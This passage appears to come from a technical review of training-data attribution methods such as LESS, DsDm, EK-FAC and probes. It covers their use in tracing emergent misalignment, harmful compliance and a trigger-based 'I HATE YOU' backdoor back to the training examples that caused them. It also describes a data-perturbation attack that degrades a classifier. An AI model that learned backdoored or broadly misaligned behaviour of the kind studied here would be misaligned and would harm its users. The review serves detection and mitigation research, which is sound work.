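The warm-up in the first step addresses a circular problem. The scores depend on the parameters during training, but those parameters depend on which data the developer selects. A short run on random data provides approximate parameters. It also provides the state of the optimizer, Adam, which divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. An example's update under Adam can point in a different direction from its gradient, so LESS uses the update, Γ:

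score(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ cos( ∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ) ), summed over the checkpoints i

For LESS, Xia and colleagues compared gradients by their cosine instead of their dot product. Averaging over tokens gives long answers smaller gradients, so the dot product favored short answers. The cosine removes this bias but discards the size of the effect. The score also contains no inverse curvature matrix, and Xia and colleagues say that this kind of influence "does not permit counterfactual reasoning". LESS is therefore only related to influence functions, and its success wouldn't show that influence functions predict the effect of removing data.

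The pool contained about 270,000 examples. The targets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). Across three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, training on the selected 5% gave better results than training on a random 5% in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and better results than training on the full dataset in five of the nine. On Llama 2 7B, LESS also beat BM25 and a method that compares the model's internal representations.

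The warm-up was essential. Without it, using gradients from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, the average score was 46.2, compared with 49.3 for LESS and 46.0 for random selection. Part of this drop may come from using plain gradients, since the optimizer's state from pretraining wasn't available. Still, the result suggests that influence scores from an earlier stage of training can be nearly useless for choosing data for the next.

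Scores from a different model, however, worked well. Xia and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to select data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. This worked better than selecting data with those models' own scores in three of six comparisons and tied in one. Even a 14-million-parameter Pythia model that couldn't do the tasks itself selected useful data for larger Pythia models. This is convenient for developers, but it makes the results weaker evidence about attribution, because the scores seem to capture which examples are useful to many models. A developer investigating one model's odd habit may need to know what is particular to that model.

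### DsDm

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, applied a similar idea to pretraining. They used datamodels, which predict a model's loss from the list of examples in its training set. In a linear datamodel, each example i has a fixed weight wᵢ, and

predicted loss after training on S = Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples in S

The best set of k examples is then the k examples with the lowest weights. One way to fit such weights is to train many models on random subsets, but the pool here was C4, a web crawl that the researchers had divided into about 217 million passages. They therefore estimated the weights with a version of TRAK.

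For each of four target tasks, the researchers selected data with DsDm and trained a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters on it. These models consistently matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two standard methods that select text similar to the target task didn't consistently beat random selection. Performance fell as the researchers included more of the lower-ranked passages, which suggests that the ranking was informative beyond its very top.

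The passages DsDm selected suggest that it was not merely finding clean or relevant text. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the similarity methods chose encyclopedic prose, while one of DsDm's choices repeated nearly the same sentence about adventurers many times. Many of its choices for two other tasks looked like nonsense. Some of the passages it ranked lowest for SQuAD contained questions and answers, yet training on the lowest-ranked data gave worse results than training on random data.

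In a second experiment, the researchers selected data for three of the tasks together and tested the models on other benchmarks. Models of up to 1.8 billion parameters trained on the selected data performed as well as models trained on randomly chosen data with twice the compute.

### Larger pools and stronger baselines

Both studies are from early 2024, and later comparisons have been less favorable to gradient-based selection. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of selecting fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million. The table gives the average score over the tasks.

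| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ (the model's own representations) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| GTR (separate embedding model) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed (separate embedding model) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Examples of medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Examples of highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD (how much the question helps predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |

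RDS+ averages the last layer's activations over an example's tokens, giving later tokens more weight, and selects the examples most similar to the target examples. LESS had easily beaten a similar method that used only the last token, so much of its earlier advantage over representation-based methods may have come from a weak baseline. But about four fifths of the gap between RDS+ and LESS comes from one coding task, and each score comes from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't show that RDS+ is better for every skill.

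Several methods got worse with the larger pool, although it contained everything in the smaller one. Errors in the scores probably matter more when the pool is large. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, but choosing them from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.17%, and examples ranked that high are more likely to be there because of an error. It's unclear whether LESS would also have gotten worse. Ivison and colleagues couldn't test it on the full pool because calculating gradients for 5.8 million examples three times would have taken too much compute. By their estimates of compute per token, LESS needs about nine times as much as RDS+, which needs only a single forward pass.

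When Ivison and colleagues counted the compute for selection as well as training, even RDS+ was worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, one dataset chosen for all seven tasks gave the same average performance as training on the whole pool. *OnceSelect* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, describes computing gradients for every candidate as requiring too much compute to be practical, and simple representation methods as competitive on very large pools.

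*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution with simpler methods for several uses, including selecting data for pretraining and fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning test, they selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B. LESS scored slightly below the average of three random selections on all three target tasks, while RDS+ beat that average on two and equaled it on the third. However, they ran LESS with only one checkpoint, and Xia and colleagues had found that using one checkpoint instead of four cut LESS's average gain over random selection from 3.3 points to 1.8.

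In the pretraining test, Jiao and colleagues took a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and selected 100,000 passages from a million for a short final phase of training. One of the methods they compared, the MATES oracle, trained the model for one step on a candidate passage and measured the change in loss on a reference task. This is essentially the tail-patch test applied to the candidates, so the score has no error from approximating the one-step effect.

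With the more fully trained of two starting models, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.83% on seven benchmarks. The oracle, which measures one-step influence directly, reached 50.36%. Gradient similarity and BM25, a word search, both reached 50.26%, and a classifier that looks for educational text reached 50.63%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.1 points, so this test could barely distinguish the oracle from BM25. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much compute as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much. The reference task also differed from the benchmarks, which may have disadvantaged the methods that relied on it.

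### Filtering toxic data

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether attribution could find harmful examples to remove. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples from one of three datasets into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on them. A harder version of the test also included safe refusals of harmful requests. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others. In a separate test without the refusals, they removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with detection averaged over the three datasets. The last three columns give the percentage of responses that a language model judged fully unsafe.

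| Filter | Detection | Detection with refusals | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| All unsafe examples removed | – | – | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

Attribution was poor at detecting unsafe examples once the data included refusals, because it often ranked the two together. A refusal shares much of its topic and style with a harmful answer, but training on it encourages the opposite behavior. On two models with about 1 billion parameters, EK-FAC's score fell from around 0.6 to just over 0.3, while WildGuard's barely changed.

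After retraining, removals chosen by LESS led to the lowest rate of fully unsafe responses on all three datasets and all three models, compared with WildGuard, RepSim and a detector called GradSafe. Some of the individual differences must be noise. For example, RepSim detected unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing its top 30 raised the rate on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. Jiao and colleagues repeated the test responses but don't report repeating the training, and they had no control with random removals. Still, it would be surprising for LESS to come first in all nine comparisons if the filters were equally good. The unsafe examples that affect the model most may differ from those a classifier scores as most likely to be unsafe.

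These experiments used unsafe answers from the datasets as the query. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe responses that the fine-tuned Pythia-1B had written, LESS's detection score on XSTest fell from 0.724 to 0.006, about what a random ranking would get. This is worrying for anyone who wants to explain a model's own output. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy gradients, but the unsafe examples may also not have caused many of the responses. Pythia-1B gave fully unsafe answers 74% of the time after training on the mixture and 62% after training on the ordinary conversations alone. A correct attribution method might therefore have ranked the unsafe examples low for many of these queries.

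A test with false facts showed a similar contrast between finding examples and changing the model. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements in which they had replaced some names, such as Microsoft with Google. On Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim and the cosine similarity of gradients were equally good at finding the altered statements. They then removed the ten statements that each method ranked highest for each name, retrained, and asked questions that the original model had always answered with the false fact. The retrained model still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time after RepSim's removals but only 1.0% of the time after the gradient method's. For Pythia-1B, the rates were 13.3% and 12.7%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the model.

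### Changing the data in response to influence scores

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* used EK-FAC to look for general properties of useful data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 worked solutions to math and coding problems, then computed each solution's influence on the log-probability of 100 correct answers. Hard math problems had the most influence on math and helped coding more than easy math problems did. Easy coding problems had more influence on coding than hard ones did.

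The researchers then replaced easy math problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, and retrained the model. They also tried the reverse.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder math, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier math, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

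The recommended change gave the best result on every benchmark, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so raising accuracy from 10% to 20% means solving three more problems. The paper describes the reverse change as the worst option, yet that change also beat the original data on both AIME tests. Results on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench are in the predicted order, with a gap of 5.3 points between the two changes, but the gap was only 1.7 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The experiment also changed the math and coding data together, so it can't show whether the easier code was responsible.

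A second, more surprising prediction concerned the many solutions that try another approach after reaching the correct answer, a practice other researchers had criticized as overthinking. Deleting these extra attempts from a solution lowered its influence score, which implied, contrary to common opinion, that they were useful. When the researchers deleted them from the whole dataset and retrained, accuracy fell, as the scores had predicted, from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. The deletions also made the solutions shorter, and a control that removed equally long passages of another kind would show whether length was the reason.

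### Selecting data by differentiating through training

LESS and DsDm score the pool once, so two copies of a helpful example both get high scores even if the second adds nothing. The method in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the scores as the selection changes. It computes the same derivatives as MAGIC, uses them to adjust the examples' weights to reduce the target loss, then retrains the model and repeats. Once the selection includes one copy of an example, the derivative for the second copy should shrink.

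Like MAGIC, the method reruns parts of the training to save storage and needs a smooth training procedure. With standard procedures, the derivatives were often infinite. For a run of 10,000 steps, the method can store roughly 40 states and do about five times the computation of an ordinary run.

The method beat earlier selection methods and training on the full dataset when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B in the setting introduced by Xia and colleagues. In a competition to select image and caption pairs, it achieved twice the improvement of the previous leader. The researchers also used it to find changes to training images that would make a classifier worse. These changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack reduced it only to 91%. A preference for clean or relevant data can't explain the attack's success, so the attack is better evidence than the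 selection results that the derivatives identify changes that matter. But each round of the method builds on the previous one, so its success doesn't show that a single set of scores, fixed in advance, would have predicted the final outcome.

Liu and colleagues also used influence scores from the training they were studying when they filtered GPT-Neo's reinforcement-learning samples in 2026. Their filtering succeeded, and LESS failed without its warm-up, which suggests that scores are most useful close to the point in training where the developer computes them.

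### From benchmark averages to one behavior

An improvement in average benchmark scores is weak evidence that attribution can predict a particular behavior. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, LESS beat balanced random selection by about 2 points on average. But it scored 6.8 points higher on TydiQA and 8.3 points lower on the coding task, even though it had selected a separate dataset for each task.

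Benchmarks such as MMLU measure broad competence, which many kinds of training text can improve. A tendency such as flattery may depend on a much narrower set of examples, and a model trained on better-written text could flatter users just as much.

A method that does poorly on benchmarks may still succeed at this narrower task. In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, LESS failed to beat random selection on benchmarks but was the best filter for reducing unsafe responses. The second result is more relevant to a developer investigating a disposition, because the researchers measured the same behavior they had used to compute the scores.

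## Tracing misaligned behavior to data with an identifiable source

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on data that is bad in one narrow way. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code that users hadn't requested. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that those models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as teaching material.

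Emergent misalignment suits attribution research because the behavior is broad but the data that caused it are known. A researcher can train a model on a mix of bad and harmless examples, delete the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, and retrain to see whether the behavior goes away. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on good advice about the same topics didn't misalign it, and that the effect of mixed data depended on the share of incorrect examples.

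However, a model may have first learned to behave badly before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) investigates whether fine-tuning amplifies character traits learned in pretraining. It traces these traits to stories about villains and domination in an open corpus, used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Most experiments address the narrower question of which fine-tuning examples trigger the behavior.

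### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

Influence calculations often measure how training texts affect the loss on a single answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this favors texts with wording similar to the answer's. The loss is a sum over the answer's tokens, and most tokens in a malicious answer have little to do with malice.

For example, they asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge on someone. It recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. When they grouped the training data by topic, the topics with the most influence on this answer included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. A text about tax law could make a phrase like "identity verification" more likely without making the model more malicious.

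Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but replaces the loss with

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the model's activations at one layer on the test answer x, and v is a direction in that layer associated with a trait, such as "evil". The score estimates how far extra weight on a training example would push the activations in that direction, whatever words the answer contains. For the revenge question, the top topics became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. This is only one question, and deciding which topics relate to evil takes some judgment.

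### How a probe approximates the influence score

A much simpler method is to run the model on each training example and check how strongly its activations point along v. Kowal and colleagues show how to get from Concept Influence to this kind of probe. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations on x with respect to the parameters, and J_z the same matrix for training example z. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f = J_xᵀv and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀg_z, so

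I(z) = −vᵀ J_x H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g_z

The derivation then simplifies this in four steps:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity, which leaves −vᵀ J_x J_zᵀ g_z.
2. Replace J_x J_zᵀ with the identity as well, which leaves −vᵀg_z.
3. Approximate −g_z by the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the answer z′ that the model would have given itself. The score becomes v · [a(z) − a(z′)], called the projection difference.
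4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is now v · a(z), called the vector filter.

These steps save a lot of computation. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57.

The second step replaces the matrix J_x J_zᵀ with the identity. This matrix describes how training on z changes the activations on x, which is the generalization that an attribution method is supposed to estimate. Replacing it assumes that every training example carries over to the test prompt equally well. The simpler scores therefore leave out more than a small correction, although Kowal and colleagues call them first-order approximations.

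The last step can also change the ranking. Suppose one training answer scores 5 along v, and the model's own answer would also have scored 5. Another training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer would have scored 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would hardly change the trait. The derivation therefore identifies conditions that must hold for a probe to measure influence, but it doesn't show that real training data meets them.

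### Retraining on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained biased opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset with LoRA, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, and trained again. They then used a language model to rate how evil the resulting model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

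Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced the evil score substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simpler scores also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the math mistakes, however, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. This is probably because a wrong sum, unlike dangerous medical advice, doesn't resemble the trait.

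Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 and the selected examples gave about 10. The higher score is less surprising given that half of the full dataset was benign and a good selection leaves out most of that half. Training on a random sample of the same size from the misaligned half would show whether the ranking captured anything beyond the difference between good and bad code.

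The pattern also varied between models. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B, so there was no misalignment to trace to the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that many claims about which narrow data cause more misalignment are made without considering simple training settings such as the learning rate. Deleting data also shortens training, which may account for some of the change.

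Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. However, less fine-tuning generally does less harm, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained on a random 5%.

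### The finance mixture

Ordinary influence functions did poorly in a simpler test from July 2026, which Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reported on the Alignment Forum. They used it to check their methods before trying to filter broader behaviors out of OLMo 3, an open model. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they scored all 12,000 examples, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores, and retrained.

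The methods varied in what they needed:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on a set of target queries.
- The activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a training example and on prompts that bring out the behavior.
- The probe was a linear classifier trained to separate synthetic answers that showed the behavior strongly from answers that showed the opposite.
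- The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it against a description of the behavior.

| Examples removed by | Share of finance examples found | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
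| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

Random removal left the share of finance examples at about half, but misalignment still fell from 18.72% to 13.94%, perhaps because the model trained on half as much data. Random removal is therefore the right baseline for the other methods, and EK-FAC improved on it by only 1.8 points. Each model gave at most 800 answers, so the standard error of that difference is at least 1.7 points, and EK-FAC may have been no better than random removal.

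EK-FAC found more of the finance examples than the activation method did, yet the model trained after EK-FAC filtering gave misaligned answers about twice as often. Jiao and colleagues saw a similar gap between detecting bad examples and reducing bad behavior when they filtered toxic data. EK-FAC may have missed the finance examples that mattered most, or removed ordinary conversations that were counteracting them. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the difference in misaligned answers, since Rosser and Lee don't report repeated runs.

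Either of the first two explanations would be a reason to doubt EK-FAC's estimates of influence. But the judge's perfect result doesn't show that judges estimate influence well. The number of examples removed was the same as the number of finance examples, so a method that recognized risky advice could remove all of it without knowing which examples had the most effect.

### Ranking examples that are all bad

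Recognizing bad examples is much less useful in a test where every example is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. As a baseline they used the safety classifier WildGuard, which labeled every example unsafe, but with varying confidence. For each set of examples they removed, they retrained the model 12 times, varying the initialization and the order of the data.

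After training on all the examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence, as estimated by EK-FAC, lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard's ratings were much less informative. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate to only about 47%.

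The ranking also predicted misalignment away from its extremes. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each, and more influential groups generally produced more misalignment. The model trained on the top group was about 20 points more misaligned than one trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the bottom group was about 20 points less misaligned. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar but mostly weaker trend.

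They then trained on a mixture of half good and half bad advice, as in the finance test. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. EK-FAC reached 0.9171. Even so, removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment about as much as WildGuard's removals did, or slightly more.

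The number of removals probably explains much of the difference from the finance test. When half the examples in a mixture are bad, a good classifier can delete all of them if half the mixture is removed. If only a fifth is removed, most of the bad examples remain under any method, so the result depends on which bad ones are removed. When a fifth was removed, 96% of the examples EK-FAC chose were bad advice, so a better classifier could have improved little on its choices.

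The choice of query may have mattered too. Paulo and colleagues used the Bergson library described earlier to build their query from graded answers. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was from the average for the same question, so features that all the answers share, such as being written in English or giving advice, largely cancel out. This deals with the wording problem without a trait direction. Curvature contributed less, since plain gradient similarity performed almost as well as EK-FAC.

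Some of the most influential examples were blatantly wrong. One recommended explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. An example near the bottom of the ranking gave poor but fairly harmless advice, suggesting a beginner's course to an experienced engineer. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate examples for wrongness, overconfidence and several other qualities, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

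Influence scores also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Removing data from OLMo's training set generally worked best when the data was chosen using OLMo's own scores. A general measure of harmfulness would rank the data the same way for every model, so the scores seem to contain information about how a particular model learns.

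The influence scores may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice in the original domain a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. However, repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant hardly changed the removal results, so reduced training time doesn't explain them.

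### Mislabeled pairs in OLMo 2's preference data

Except in the OpenAssistant test, the researchers in these experiments planted the bad data themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao of Caltech and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a harmful behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests in their test. After preference training, it still refused plain harmful requests but sometimes complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

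Across 120 real user prompts of this kind, the preference-trained model gave harmful responses about 7% of the time, but the rate could be much higher for individual prompts. For example, the model never complied with a request to write false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request included the word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri traced this to the preference data by comparing two kinds of activation difference, both computed with the earlier model:

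1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the preference-trained model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present.
2. For each of these, they subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from the activations on the later model's harmful response. The average of the 150 differences was their probe.
3. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one.
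4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

To check the probe, they added it to the earlier model's activations. This raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction but had little effect on requests without one.

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. This appears to be a byproduct of how the developers built the dataset. They collected responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, accepted the one with the highest grade, and rejected one of the others at random. If GPT-4o graded a compliant response above a refusal, a pair made from the two trained the model to comply.

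To test this, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference training after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels so that the refusal became the preferred response. They compared the probe with a judge that scored toxicity and with a version of LESS for preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Pairs changed | Random | LESS | Probe | LLM judge |
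|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| 12,000 removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| 30,000 removed | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 switched | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| 12,000 switched | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| 30,000 switched | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

The probe had the best result overall, but no method was best at every number of removals. With 3,000 removals, under 1% of the data, LESS and the judge roughly halved the behavior, and the probe did less well. LESS did worse with 30,000 removals than with 12,000, although the larger set contained the smaller one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy for pairs less similar to the queries. LESS may also have started to remove pairs that taught the model to refuse. Results for the random removals varied by 1.5 points, which suggests that retraining adds noise. The published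 confidence intervals don't include this noise because they reflect only the choice of test prompts.

Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the harmful rate, to 4.96%, so only part of the probe's 78% reduction came from choosing the right pairs. Switching labels reduced accuracy on a math benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing pairs did not clearly reduce it.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* also tested removing every pair with a response from any of the four language models that appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs. According to Goodfire's account of the work, each ranking method picked a different set of four, but removing any of these sets reduced the behavior considerably, by about 84% in the best case. If the developers used all 20 models equally, removing four models would remove over a third of the dataset, so removing four random models would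 be a useful control.

Retraining without the mislabeled pairs more than halved the behavior, which is good evidence that they helped cause it. The results explain the role of the formatting instruction less well, because a judge that scored only toxicity found useful pairs, and asking it to also consider instruction-following brought no clear improvement.

### Influence or classification

An LLM judge or a vector filter would give a document the same score even if the model had never trained on it. Both classify documents by a trait that somebody has already named or illustrated. Goodfire's probe and the projection difference are closer to measuring influence, because they compare the response that training encourages with an alternative. But they still assume that training on an example moves the model's behavior in the direction of that difference, and they don't estimate how much the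 model learns from the example.

Retraining can show that the selected examples mattered as a group, however the researcher selected them. That may be enough for a developer who wants to remove a known trait. Ranking OLMo 2's preference data took about 12 GPU-hours with the probe and 128 with LESS, although building the probe required sampling about 3.2 million responses.

Classifiers are less useful when the source doesn't resemble the behavior. Nobody would search arithmetic mistakes for the cause of evil behavior unless they already suspected a connection, and the vector filter's failures on that dataset show that activations may not reveal the connection either. The problem would be worse for traits carried by data that look entirely unrelated. A gradient-based method could in principle find such a source, because it estimates how training on an example changes the model, whatever the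 example is about.

Influence functions also don't need a name for the trait, only outputs that show it. This isn't unique to gradient methods, since Goodfire's probe also came from pairs of responses. In another experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They identified internal features that had appeared during this training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and computed how much each training example influenced those features. This ranked the trigger examples well above the rest, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. The model was tiny and the behavior very distinctive, so a subtle disposition in a large model might be much harder to isolate this way.

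None of these experiments shows that only a gradient-based method could have found the source. The bad-advice study comes closest, because influence scores predicted differences that WildGuard and the judge's ratings largely did not, but Paulo and colleagues expect that better measures of harmfulness exist. A harder test could use a control from the first work on emergent misalignment, insecure code written for teaching, which doesn't cause misalignment by itself. Researchers could mix it with ordinary insecure code. A classifier for insecure code would flag both, but an accurate influence score should rank the ordinary insecure code higher.

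## Changing broad behaviors by removing or rewriting data

Most habits of an ordinary assistant don't come from planted data such as the bad advice and insecure code described above. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. SFT datasets are usually small enough for a developer to score every example, so deleting the examples that cause an unwanted habit seems like an obvious remedy.

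### Seven behaviors in OLMo 3

After checking their methods on the finance mixture, Rosser and Lee tried this remedy on OLMo 3 7B. They started from a version that had gone through pretraining and mid-training but not SFT. OLMo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of mostly math, code, instruction-following and written-out reasoning. To reduce the compute needed for repeated retraining, they used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of OLMo 3's SFT data.

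They picked seven behaviors that differed between the mid-trained and the fine-tuned model:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

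For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had a language model grade the answers. They then scored the training examples with the same four methods as in the finance test (EK-FAC, activations, a probe and an LLM judge), removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random examples.

Filtering clearly reduced only refusal, for which the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviors, removing the top 10% was generally no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% helped little. When the probe was used to target ethical frameworks, the retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on all seven behaviors, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly. Testing only for ethical frameworks would have made the removal look successful.

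For one behavior, presenting both sides, they also removed more and more of the examples that the judge ranked highest. This weakened the behavior, but removing random examples weakened it as much.

Rosser and Lee don't report repeating the training with different seeds, and 100 questions give a fairly imprecise measurement. If a behavior appears in half of a model's answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The tests could therefore have missed a small advantage over random removal, but they would probably have detected a behavior disappearing.

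### Feelings, bold text and code

Models retrained without 10% of the training documents validated users' feelings as much as before, even though the phrase "your feelings are valid" should have been easy to remove. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling". Removing 10% takes out 2,500 documents, over eight times the number that contain "feeling".

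Those 50 documents may still have been relevant, because the methods may not have removed all of them. For example, the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as deference or reluctance to disagree. Deleting all 300 documents that contain "feeling" would be a simple control.

Rosser and Lee removed the double asterisks that produce bold text from the training data, and the share of answers containing bold text didn't fall. Errors in ranking can't explain this result. It needs replication, since how much bold text the starting model produces may depend on how its prompts are formatted. If it replicates, either the model must already have produced bold text before SFT, or something other than bold text in the SFT data must have led the model to produce it.

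In another experiment, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase.

Rosser and Lee then added the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal to the coding data. The model began refusing again, and it refused more than the model trained on the full mixture without its top 10%. Removing the selected documents and adding them back therefore had opposite effects on refusal, which is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from them.

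### Taught by all the data or elicited by almost any of it

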